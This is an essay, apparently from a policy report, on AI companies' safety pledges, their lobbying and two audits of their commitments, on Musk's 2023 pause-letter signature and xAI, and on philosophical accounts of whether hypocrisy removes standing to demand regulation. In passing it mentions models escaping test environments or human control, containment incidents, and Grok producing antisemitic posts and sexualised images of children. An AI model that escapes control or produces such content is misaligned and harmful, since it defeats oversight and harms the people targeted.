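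The policy is also the best example of a public commitment changing what companies did. Anthropic says the 2023 version forced it to build much better filters against weapons misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and nine more companies eventually followed. Legislators in California, New York and the EU then made such frameworks compulsory. The policy stopped changing Anthropic's practice when the next safeguards became too expensive for the company to provide alone. It had reached version 3.4 by 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026, title page). Anthropic can rewrite its rules this often, so they don't bind it as a law would.

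### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta both objected to SB 1047 in writing. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. By then, Hassabis was speaking publicly about the need for international rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer, though Google complained that the AI Act could slow Europe down.

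Google also promised the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report with each significant new model. In March 2025 it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before publishing the model's report. Google called the release experimental, but that label did not reduce the risk the report was supposed to describe, because the public could already use the model.

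Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, openly opposes regulation, and the company's lobbying is fairly consistent with that. Meta refused to sign the European code, and the tracker of AI election spending lists four committees funded by the company. Two of them, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant when the tracker was compiled, and Meta's total spending stood at only $1.9 million.

Meta's leaders have taken different public positions. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July 2026 letter about pacing, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for their gloom. Zuckerberg also told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web reports that days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia and Microsoft in supporting a letter that presented openly released models as the path to safety.

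Both men could be sincere if Zhao fears automated AI research and Zuckerberg doesn't. Brunsson would expect Meta to benefit from the disagreement, because researchers worried about safety can see that a senior colleague shares their concerns, and opponents of regulation can listen to the chief executive. The public should judge Meta's position by what Zuckerberg does, since he controls the company.

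Elon Musk is the opposite case, because the safety record of his company, xAI, is weaker than his statements on regulation would suggest. He deserves credit for supporting SB 1047 in August 2024, when most of the industry opposed it. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code, which at least fits Musk's stated concerns.

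### Two audits

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of them scored every indicator independently, agreeing in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

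The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last, with four. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds.)

These scores measure what companies have documented, which may differ from what they have done. A company with excellent security that kept the details secret would get no points, and one that convincingly described a programme could get a point even if the programme barely functioned. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Some companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound even though they make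 no models that produce either. The audit is therefore good at finding companies that can't point to any evidence, but a high score doesn't rule out either kind of decoupling.

The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgment. The institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including their answers to a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3, and xAI failed. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both Cs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

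| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance and accountability, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 66.7% | C− | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F | F |

The companies score much better for having policies than for being ready for the dangers their leaders describe. Means-ends decoupling could explain this gap, but it may also be that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. In that case, even a company that kept all its promises would get a poor grade for existential safety. One of the experts' criticisms was that "detection is not prevention", since much current research helps people notice a model's bad behaviour but not stop it.

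They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Competition may explain the retreat, but the companies knew they had competitors when they made these pledges, so they bear some responsibility for promising more than they were prepared to do.

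The experts also thought that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI sounded more reassuring than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. They advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments, and Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. The evidence ends in early June, so the grades don't reflect the July letter, Brockman's decision to stop donating or Anthropic's delayed training run. Some of the experts also campaign for AI regulation, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether a few harsh graders lowered a company's grade.

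### What outsiders cannot observe

American lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took or what changes it asked for. Companies also belong to trade associations, which can oppose a bill without revealing which members wanted them to. A developer could praise a bill in public, let its association fight it, and leave almost no record of having done so. Bores accuses technology companies in general of doing this. Outsiders usually learn of a particular case only from a leak, a records request or a legislator who talks.

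Campaign money can be just as hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Sledge's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. On the other side, Public First Action has $30 million from donors it doesn't have to name.

Outsiders can't see whether companies apply their safety policies to models the public never uses, or how often executives overrule the people in charge of safety. Anthropic now publishes reports on its overall risk every three to six months, which cover some internal models. But the company chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review only in certain cases. The evaluators who have started work there may be able to fill some of these gaps.

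Outsiders can't find out whether Anthropic would have honoured its old promise to pause, because it withdrew the promise before it had to decide. They also may not see the company's lobbying, which happens in legislators' offices. Any developer could fix the lobbying problem now by publishing every amendment it proposes and its position on each bill that its trade associations oppose. This would cost very little and wouldn't slow its work on models, so no developer needs to wait for its rivals to do the same.

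## Elon Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. He had registered an AI company thirteen days before the date on the letter. This is probably the best-known example of an AI leader asking others to stop while starting his own company. It is also easier to check than most, because the company's registration, the letter and parts of Musk's sworn testimony are public.

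### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February 2023 | News reports say that Musk is approaching researchers about a rival to ChatGPT |
| 9 March 2023 | Musk registers X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the pause letter |
| 14 April 2023 | The Nevada filing comes to light |
| 17 April 2023 | Musk says on television that he will build "TruthGPT" |
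| 12 July 2023 | xAI launches publicly |
| November 2023 | xAI announces its first model, Grok-1 |
| August 2024 | Grok-2 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3, with about ten times the computing power of Grok-2 |

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He later sued the company, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk incorporated xAI before he signed the letter, although Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which covers the trial, puts the signing shortly before the incorporation. The incorporation filing is dated 9 March and lists Musk as the only director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.

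The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) mentions a report from that April that Musk had also bought thousands of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for a generative AI project. By xAI's launch in July, he had recruited eleven co-founders, several of them from Google DeepMind.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that now grades AI companies on safety, wrote the letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

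The letter didn't define "more powerful". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run. It also said it didn't want to stop other AI research or the use of models already on the market.

A six-month pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. xAI did some of its work on Grok-1 before then, but Grok-1 was below the letter's threshold, GPT-4, in both performance and training resources. By xAI's own figures, Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%. xAI also acknowledged that OpenAI had used far more data and computing power to train GPT-4. xAI first passed GPT-4 on MMLU with Grok-2, 17 months after the letter.

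Musk therefore didn't violate the letter's central demand, but that demand was easy to meet. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI, the letter's obvious target, may have kept to its terms for a while without agreeing to them.

Other parts of the letter are harder to reconcile with what Musk did. It called for a step back from "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", and he was about to add another competitor to that race. It also set out a principle with no time limit, that developers should not build powerful AI until there is good reason to believe that it will do good and that people can manage its risks. This principle is close to norm A because it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

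Musk doesn't seem to believe this yet. Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that in September 2026 Musk more or less agreed that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. Yet xAI has kept training larger models. His conduct is consistent with the letter's demand for a six-month pause, but not with the principle behind it.

Musk can reply that people who sign an open letter don't endorse every sentence in it. The institute conceded this in its FAQs, and said that most signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign. At the trial, Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed. That answer was weaker, because nobody had accused him of breaking a contract. He owned an AI laboratory and, by signing, told the public what he thought such laboratories ought to do.

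### What other people knew

The letter lists Musk as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter" and doesn't mention X.AI. Two other signatories, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, are listed as the heads of AI companies, so readers could see why they might be suspected of wanting to hold back competitors.

Musk's plans weren't a complete secret. The Information had reported in February that he was trying to recruit researchers, and Nevada's business register is public. But a report of recruiting is much less definite than a registered company, and the filing surfaced only on 14 April, as AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) recounts. That was more than three weeks after the date on the letter and long after the first wave of publicity. Until then, most readers would have taken him for a worried outsider.

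Musk may have told the Future of Life Institute about xAI privately, since he knew the institute well and had given it $10 million in 2015. No public evidence shows whether he did. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked at the trial why he hadn't disclosed xAI, Musk answered only that the letter was non-binding and didn't say he had told anyone.

Disclosing X.AI would have done Musk very little harm. The company had no model in March 2023, so he could have signed the letter as its founder and promised that it would join the pause. That would have made the letter more persuasive, because readers would have seen a competitor accepting the same limit. Instead he withheld a conflict of interest that readers needed to know about, so the charge of concealment is largely fair.

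Mostaque is a useful comparison with Musk. His company, Stability AI, was best known for generating images but also competed in text. In an October 2022 email that Willison (2026) reproduces, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small open model "before Stability or someone else does". Four weeks after the date on the pause letter, Stability released StableLM, a set of text models far smaller than GPT-4.

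Mostaque had therefore also called for a pause that would bind the companies ahead of him and leave his own free to catch up. People could doubt his motives just as they doubt Musk's, but they couldn't accuse him of hiding his interest, because the letter named his company. He soon said publicly that he didn't agree with everything in the letter or think a six-month pause was the best idea.

### Three explanations for signing

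In its April 2025 countersuit, OpenAI alleged that Musk had "quietly created" xAI and then backed the pause "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up", according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to ‘take down’ AI rival*.

If this is right, we would expect Musk to support limits that hurt the leaders more than him, say little about his own company, and try other ways of slowing OpenAI down. He did all three. A pause above the level of GPT-4 would not have held X.AI back for months. Musk had also complained to Altman in a text a few months before the letter, when OpenAI reached a valuation of $20 billion, that it was "a bait and switch", according to Sherwood News. He and several investors tried to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025, while he was suing it.

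OpenAI is not a neutral source, however, and its own chief executive, Sam Altman, had thought about rivals in much the same way. He argued in a 2022 email that releasing an open model would make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The explanation also fits poorly with the dates, because Musk was publicly warning about AI in 2014, before OpenAI existed. In addition, the institute's staff, not Musk, chose the GPT-4 threshold.

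Musk later gave a different account, writing that he had known the letter would be futile and had signed it to be on record as recommending a pause. If he expected it to fail, he can't have been counting on it to stall OpenAI. But he gave this explanation after the letter had failed, when it was convenient for him.

The second explanation is that Musk sincerely wanted everyone to pause but wouldn't stay out of the race alone, which would make him a conditional cooperator. He said something close to this at xAI's launch in July 2023. He would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. On this view, he could register a company in March and sign the letter two weeks later without contradicting himself.

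Someone in that position should support laws that bind his own company. Musk did so in August 2024, when he posted on X in support of California's SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI's larger models as well as OpenAI's. That post was one of the best pieces of evidence he had, but when Savitt asked him in court whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, Musk didn't know off the top of his head, according to Techyes' *Musks broader ai safety commitment or lack thereof comes up*.

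Musk's time in government fits less well with the pause letter, which had asked for capable new regulators dedicated to AI. In early 2025 he was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff. *Letter from Blumenthal to xAI* (Blumenthal, 2025) cites reports that DOGE planned to dismiss as many as 500 employees of the federal standards agency, including most staff at its AI Safety Institute. The senator was objecting to a conflict of interest, since the work overlapped with xAI's business. DOGE made cuts across the government, so the reported plan doesn't prove that Musk wanted weaker oversight of AI, but it does suggest that protecting such oversight wasn't a priority for him.

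The third explanation is that Musk wanted a pause, saw that nobody would agree to one, and only then decided to compete. The timeline rules out the simple version, because he registered the company before the letter and was recruiting before that. He might still have been undecided in March and committed only in July, since registering a company is cheap and the reports in April linked the chips to a project at Twitter. But he announced TruthGPT less than four weeks after the date on the letter, so he gave the laboratories little time to respond.

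### xAI's conduct since then

A developer who enters the race reluctantly, because he fears what others will build, should at least take the easy precautions. xAI has been slow to do this. It published a draft of its risk management framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for finishing it, and completed it that August. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one several weeks later.

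That same month, Grok praised Hitler on X and repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A group of senators complained in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that this came only days after Musk had announced that Grok was much improved. A Canadian child-protection group found that Grok also produced dozens of sexualised images of children in early 2026, according to Legum. Legum also reports that xAI has asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that create nude images of people without their consent. xAI may have a sound legal objection to that law. But these harms are much easier to prevent than the loss of control Musk warns about, and competition with OpenAI doesn't explain why xAI failed to prevent them.

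The trial produced a clearer example of hypocrisy than the letter. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk testifying that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit. The next day he acknowledged that xAI is also for-profit, according to Piedmont Exedra. Savitt asked why he had never founded a nonprofit to build advanced AI. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk replied. That is a good answer to Savitt's question, but it doesn't explain why the profit motive would make OpenAI unsafe but not xAI. Unless Musk has some other reason, he is making the kind of unjustified exception for himself that Fritz and Miller describe.

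By August 2026 Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX, which had just bought Cursor, an AI coding company, for $60 billion. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind". He also told them that AI would inevitably escape human control and that his company therefore had to build it first. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) objects that if nobody can control AI, it hardly matters who builds it first.

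A coherent version of Musk's argument is that the first developer might shape an AI's goals before losing control of it. Musk said in 2023 that a "maximally curious" AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. But this gives him a reason to race only if xAI would shape those goals better than Anthropic or OpenAI would, and Grok's record makes that hard to believe.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Musk first suggested it was part of a "psy op", Legum reports. Within days he said people should believe the researchers who call their own models dangerous, and he answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that this reply committed him to nothing. Altman had at least promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk later signed the White House accord, but it carries no penalties.

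His commercial interests don't explain the endorsement very well, because they give him reasons both for and against it. A slower Anthropic would be easier for xAI to catch, but Anthropic is also a large customer. In May it agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 chips, according to Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* (2026).

Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that SpaceX released Grok 4.7 nine days after the endorsement. The release came 40 days after Grok 4.6. The timing is weak evidence of hypocrisy, since the model must have been nearly finished by the time of the endorsement and Amodei hadn't asked anyone to stop releasing models. Critics would have a stronger case if xAI kept shortening the gap between models while Musk supported pacing.

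The second of the three explanations fits best, though the first is probably part of the truth. Musk feared advanced AI long before he founded xAI, and he backed a law that would have bound the company. He also resented OpenAI and stood to gain from anything that slowed it down, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered. His fear seems real, but it has done very little to make xAI more careful.

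## Whether a hypocrite loses the right to demand regulation

Even if Musk or another AI company leader is a hypocrite about the dangers of AI, we still need to know what follows from that. Some people who make the charge want the public to reject what the leader says about AI, while others think he has no right to say it.

### "You race too"

The companies' case for a binding rule rests on roughly three claims: very capable models could do catastrophic harm, competition keeps each developer from slowing down enough on its own, and a law with inspections and penalties would slow them all. Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on who makes them, and Congress would need the same evidence to assess them if they came from a retired judge instead of Altman. Someone who rejects them because OpenAI trains models commits the *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") fallacy, which means answering an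 argument by pointing out that the speaker doesn't live by it.

*Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan 2022) discusses an Oxford student who campaigned to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes while studying on a Rhodes scholarship. Some opponents treated the scholarship as a reason to keep the statue. O'Brien and Whelan suggest that people who reason this way assume that one of two inconsistent positions must be wrong, and that a person's conduct reveals which one he really holds. They think hypocrisy shows at most that the speaker's advice is hard to follow. This slightly helps the AI companies, which say that it is hard for one company to slow down alone.

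"You race too" can also be an argument about whether AI is dangerous. *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (Todd 2019) discusses teenagers who remind their parents that the parents also went to parties with alcohol. The teenagers may mean that their parents have no right to blame them, or that the parties are harmless, since their parents turned out fine. Likewise, a critic may mean that the companies know their models best and wouldn't train them if they were so dangerous. This isn't a fallacy, but it is as weak as climate sceptics' inference that warming isn't serious because climate scientists fly.

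### The nonhypocrisy condition

Jeff and Kate both cheated on the law school test. When Jeff reproached Kate for it, she could have asked who he was to blame her. She would have been challenging his standing, or moral right to blame her, without denying that she cheated or that cheating is wrong. He can lack that standing even if everything he says is correct.

Most philosophers who write about standing accept some version of the nonhypocrisy condition, under which a person has the standing to blame someone for breaking a norm only if they are not hypocritical about that norm. The condition applies to one norm at a time, so a person who is hypocritical about one norm can still blame others for breaking a different one. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee standing, because a person might lack it for another reason, for instance because the other person's conduct is none of their business.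 Fritz and Miller add that a lack of standing weighs heavily against blaming someone but doesn't settle whether to do it.

The philosopher Macalester Bell rejects the condition that people must not be hypocrites to have the right to blame others. Bell pointed out that people can blame others in mean, petty and arrogant ways without losing that right. Anyone who accepts the condition therefore has to explain why hypocrisy is different.

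R. Jay Wallace's explanation begins with the fact that everyone has an interest in avoiding blame. A hypocrite exposes others to blame while shielding himself from it for the same fault, so he treats his interests as more important than theirs. Fritz and Miller (2019), in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, agree that this is what makes hypocritical blame objectionable, but say that Wallace hasn't explained why it costs the hypocrite a right. They also think he can't account for blame that a hypocrite keeps to himself. Their own argument has six steps:

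1. A hypocrite about a norm is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not himself, without a good reason for the difference.
2. In having that disposition, he rejects the impartiality of morality, at least for that norm.
3. Morality is impartial because people are morally equal, so he also rejects their equality with respect to that norm.
4. That equality is what gives each of us the right to blame others for breaking it.
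5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.
6. So the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm.

To support the fifth step, Fritz and Miller imagine a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to demand his inheritance. He can't base his claim on a relationship he has rejected. Arrogant people don't forfeit anything this way, because they may hold themselves to the same standard as everyone else.

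### Objections and rival accounts

Todd objects that this argument would take the right to blame from too many people. Many people in Western countries were angrier about terrorist attacks in Paris and Orlando than about similar attacks in Turkey. If they had no good reason for the difference, they too failed to treat people as equals, and the argument implies that they lost the right to blame the Paris attackers. Todd thinks they kept that right and exercised it unfairly. Fritz and Miller reply that some people blame inconsistently only because they are distracted or forgetful, without rejecting anyone's equality. This reply doesn't cover people who cared less about the Turkish victims out of prejudice, and it is hard to believe that even they lost the right to blame a murderer.

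Todd holds that people have the standing to blame someone for an act if they are committed to the values that condemn it, meaning they endorse those values and are at least somewhat motivated to act on them. Doing the same thing matters because it is usually a sign that this commitment is missing. Todd's character Samuel is a shopkeeper who is furious with a shoplifter, although he would steal from other shops if he had a car to get to them. Todd thinks Samuel has no more right to his outrage than a thief would. A critic of the AI race would be in a similar position if he had tried to found a frontier developer and failed only because nobody would invest. Even Isserow, who thinks people lose standing only by actually showing a lack of commitment, could agree that this critic has lost it, because his attempt showed that lack.

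Commitment doesn't require a perfect record. *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing* (Fritz and Miller, 2021) describes a mother who works hard at staying calm with her child but loses her temper one evening. She is still committed to staying calm. By the same standard, a developer that had missed one safety deadline could blame a rival that missed them routinely. The weakness of Todd's account is that he can't explain why a lack of commitment removes the right to blame. He suggests this may just be a basic moral fact.

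In *Let's See You Do Better*, Todd (2023) derives the nonhypocrisy condition from the broader norm that you may criticise someone by a standard only if you are better than they are by that standard. If Dan mocks Lucy's drawing of a dragon, she can tell him to draw a better one, and if he can't, he should take the criticism back. This "be better" norm is stricter than the equality account, because a critic can't satisfy it by blaming himself too. In another of Todd's examples, a vegetarian who gives in and orders meat isn't entitled to furiously call another lapsed vegetarian a contemptible animal killer, even though he feels terrible about his own lapse.

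Amodei didn't single out OpenAI for blame over the Hugging Face attack. If he had, the two accounts could have led to different verdicts on him. Fritz and Miller's verdict would have depended on whether he blamed Anthropic as readily for its own incidents, and Todd's on whether Anthropic was better at containing its models. Anthropic might have been better, since Amodei described its incidents as less severe.

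Vogt (2024), in *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All*, defends the equality account against several objections. One concerns "hypercrites", who blame themselves more than they blame others. For example, Adrian condemns himself severely for stealing $10 from a rich person, but only mildly disapproves of Beth, who took everything a poor person owned. Like a hypocrite, Adrian seems to deny that people are equal, yet Beth can't tell him that he has no right to blame her. Vogt replies that explaining why hypocrisy is wrong is separate from explaining why it removes standing. There are several good theories of why it is wrong, but Vogt thinks only the equality account explains the loss of standing well. Tierney, in *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame*, argues that hypercrites are just as awkward for Todd's side, because someone may punish himself out of self-loathing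 without caring much about the norm.

In *Blame's Topography*, Reis-Dennis (2025) offers the newer explanation that some hypocritical blame is improper because it is inaccurate. An executive who saw a rival as uniquely reckless, when his own company did much the same, would misunderstand the industry as well as have an unfair attitude.

Bell thinks blame is valuable because it lets people mark the damage, teach the wrongdoer and everyone else, and stand up for their principles. A hypocrite's blame can still do all of this. Fritz and Miller answer that Bell has confused the value of blaming with the right to blame. They are correct that these are different, but their answer also makes the right less important. If a hypocrite's blame can be useful, people who want safer AI may have good reason to listen to it even if he has no right to blame.

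### Blaming a rival and advising a legislature

All these accounts concern blame or criticism, and a demand for regulation may contain neither. *Forgiving the Mote in Your Sister's Eye* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2022) extends the idea of standing to forgiveness. Its example is a woman who has had an affair and, without addressing the affair, forgives her partner for having neglected her. Forgiving someone involves giving up the right to blame them, so a person without that right has nothing to give up. This suggests that we can tell whether hypocrisy removes the right to say something else by asking whether saying it presupposes a right to blame.

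An executive who calls a competitor reckless does presuppose a right to blame it. When Musk testified that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit, although his own company, xAI, sought one too, he forfeited the right to blame OpenAI for seeking a profit, at least on the equality account. Other people can still blame OpenAI for that, and Musk can still blame it for other things.

A rival can also reply "you're involved in it yourself", which G. A. Cohen distinguished from "look who's talking". OpenAI could say this to Anthropic, since Anthropic's lead is part of the pressure on OpenAI to hurry. Todd argues that involvement alone doesn't remove standing. He imagines Jonas, a Nazi camp commander who secretly saves as many prisoners as he can. To keep his cover, Jonas must send a soldier to watch for escapes, so he picks the one he thinks most likely to show mercy. The soldier raises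 the alarm, and the prisoners are killed. Jonas can still blame him, even though the soldier was following Jonas's orders.

Amodei also says he takes part in something dangerous to make it less so, though running an AI company is nothing like running a death camp. If he is right, Anthropic can still blame its rivals for carelessness. However, Jonas keeps his standing to blame others because he does everything he can for the prisoners short of losing his position. A developer that used this defence would have to show that it took every precaution it could without losing its own position, and Anthropic hasn't shown that it couldn't wait longer than 14 days.

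Advising a legislature is different because it needn't involve blaming anyone. In a film that Todd quotes, Thomas Edison criticizes a workman's spring, and the workman challenges him to make a better one. Edison replies that "a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one." Todd agrees, provided that Edison is only pointing out that the spring won't work. Similarly, someone who doesn't give 10% of his income to charity can still say that we all should. Listeners may take this as blame, so he should say that it isn't meant that way. An executive who recommends a 60-day waiting period can make clear that he isn't blaming anyone by telling Congress how long his own company waits.

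O'Brien and Whelan cite Ori Herstein's view that when a speaker lacks standing, his listeners may ignore any reason that amounts to "because I asked". Congress therefore needn't pass a law just because Amodei demands one, but his hypocrisy, if he is a hypocrite, wouldn't excuse it from considering his evidence.

AI developers who demand regulation sometimes blame the legislature for the lack of it. If OpenAI condemned Congress for passing no safety law in 2025, a senator could fairly answer that the company had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws that same year. OpenAI would have lost the right to complain about the delay, but it could still ask Congress to act now.

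### Warning people and asking to be bound

People who create a danger and know about it owe a warning to anyone it threatens, even if they are behaving badly. A farmer whose bull has escaped must warn the walkers on the footpath, even if he left the gate open and is making no effort to catch it. If he kept quiet for fear of looking like a hypocrite, he would wrong them a second time. A critic therefore can't reasonably hold both that AI companies are endangering the public and that they should stop talking about it. Giving a warning doesn't excuse leaving the gate open, and the warning has to be specific enough to be useful. A developer that has measured a dangerous ability in its model owes the public more than a general remark about the risks of AI.

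Flawed people can be especially good at giving warnings. O'Brien and Whelan mention alcoholics who advise against drinking and know better than most what it does to a family. They also worry that the charge of hypocrisy encourages people to abandon good principles instead of bad conduct. Many democracies violate the human rights they profess, and it would be worse if they stopped professing them. Heck (2009), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, likewise suggests that the solution to hypocrisy might be to stop doing wrong rather than stop advocating what is right. Mark Zuckerberg openly opposes regulation, so he can race without this kind of hypocrisy, but that doesn't make anybody safer.

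Hypocrisy least threatens a person's standing to demand rules when those rules would bind him too. On the equality account, hypocrites lose their standing because they exempt themselves, and a leader who asks for a law that would punish his own company on the same terms as its rivals does not exempt himself. Tierney argues that hypocrites can still blame themselves even when they have lost the standing to blame others. It would be absurd for a thief to dismiss his own guilty conscience on the ground that he was a hypocrite, and just as odd to tell a company that it may not ask for limits on itself because it has been behaving as if it had none.

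Taken literally, the "be better" norm rules out self-criticism, since nobody is better than himself. Todd is inclined to accept this and welcomes it as a reason to stop criticising oneself. But a company can ask for a law without criticising itself or anyone else, so this result wouldn't count against the request.

However, the law must actually bind the speaker. The pause Musk called for in 2023 would have restrained his rivals and left xAI free to catch up, so calling for it was much closer to exempting himself than calling for a limit on his own next training run would have been.

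### Standing and credibility

A speaker's credibility is how much reason their conduct and record give us to believe them, and a person can be credible without having standing to blame others. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer is helping to train its next model as fast as possible and sees nothing wrong with that. She has no standing to blame engineers at a rival company for racing. But she reports that the current model broke out of its test environment in 14 of 200 trials, and she gives outside evaluators the logs and the means to repeat the test. The evaluators have very good reason to take her report seriously, particularly since it embarrasses her employer.

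A retired teacher who has never worked on AI, invested in it or wanted to do either has full standing to blame both companies. But if he says their models will escape human control by next summer, and has no data or special knowledge, that standing is no reason to believe him.

People can also regain standing more quickly than credibility. Todd's example is a film critic who raves about a film that everyone later recognises as a disaster. She can admit her mistake at once, but readers will doubt her judgment until she has been right for a while. Similarly, a leader who became sincerely committed to caution would, on Todd's account, regain the standing to blame careless rivals before the public had much reason to trust his judgment about safety.

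Isserow and Klein (2017) argue in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that hypocrites undermine their claim to moral authority, a status within a moral community that gives their condemnation its force. Fritz and Miller reply that a person can have the right to blame without that status. In January 2019, prisoners in a Brooklyn jail went without power for a week in freezing weather. Even those who were guilty of crimes and whose opinions carried no weight with anyone had a right to be angry with the warden.

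A speaker's record becomes evidence when we have to take his word for something. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then warns you that it is. If the developer would give this warning for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, your estimate should rise to about 79%. If it would give the warning for 60% of safe models, perhaps because warnings attract investors, your estimate should rise only to about 39%. If it would warn you equally often about safe and dangerous models, your estimate should stay at 30%.

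Citing the company's record is not a fallacy here, because the record helps you estimate these numbers. The record matters most for claims that nobody outside the company can check. The engineer's logs are useful partly because outsiders can repeat her test, and once they have, her trustworthiness hardly matters.

Which part of a developer's record matters depends on the claim being judged. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is good evidence about how far to trust its promises, including Amodei's conditional promise to stop. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic reports its test results honestly. OpenAI's lobbying between 2023 and 2025 gives us reason to doubt that it will support a particular bill, but little reason to doubt its account of the Hugging Face attack, which was embarrassing to publish.

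The companies also ask us to trust them about how much restraint they can manage. Carey argues in *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice* (2024) that hypocrites can wrong people by giving them a false idea of how demanding morality is. If a developer said it couldn't delay its next model by more than two weeks when it could easily delay it by six, it would mislead legislators about what they can reasonably require and give other developers an excuse to do less. Legislators should give such a claim little weight until the company lets an independent party check it.

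## Whether commercial advantage spoils the case for regulation

Legislators may also distrust a proposed rule because it would enrich the company that asked for it. David Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025, when he was the White House's chief adviser on AI, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, that could be a reason to doubt that a rule Anthropic supports is good, that the company deserves credit for supporting it, or that the company should help write it.

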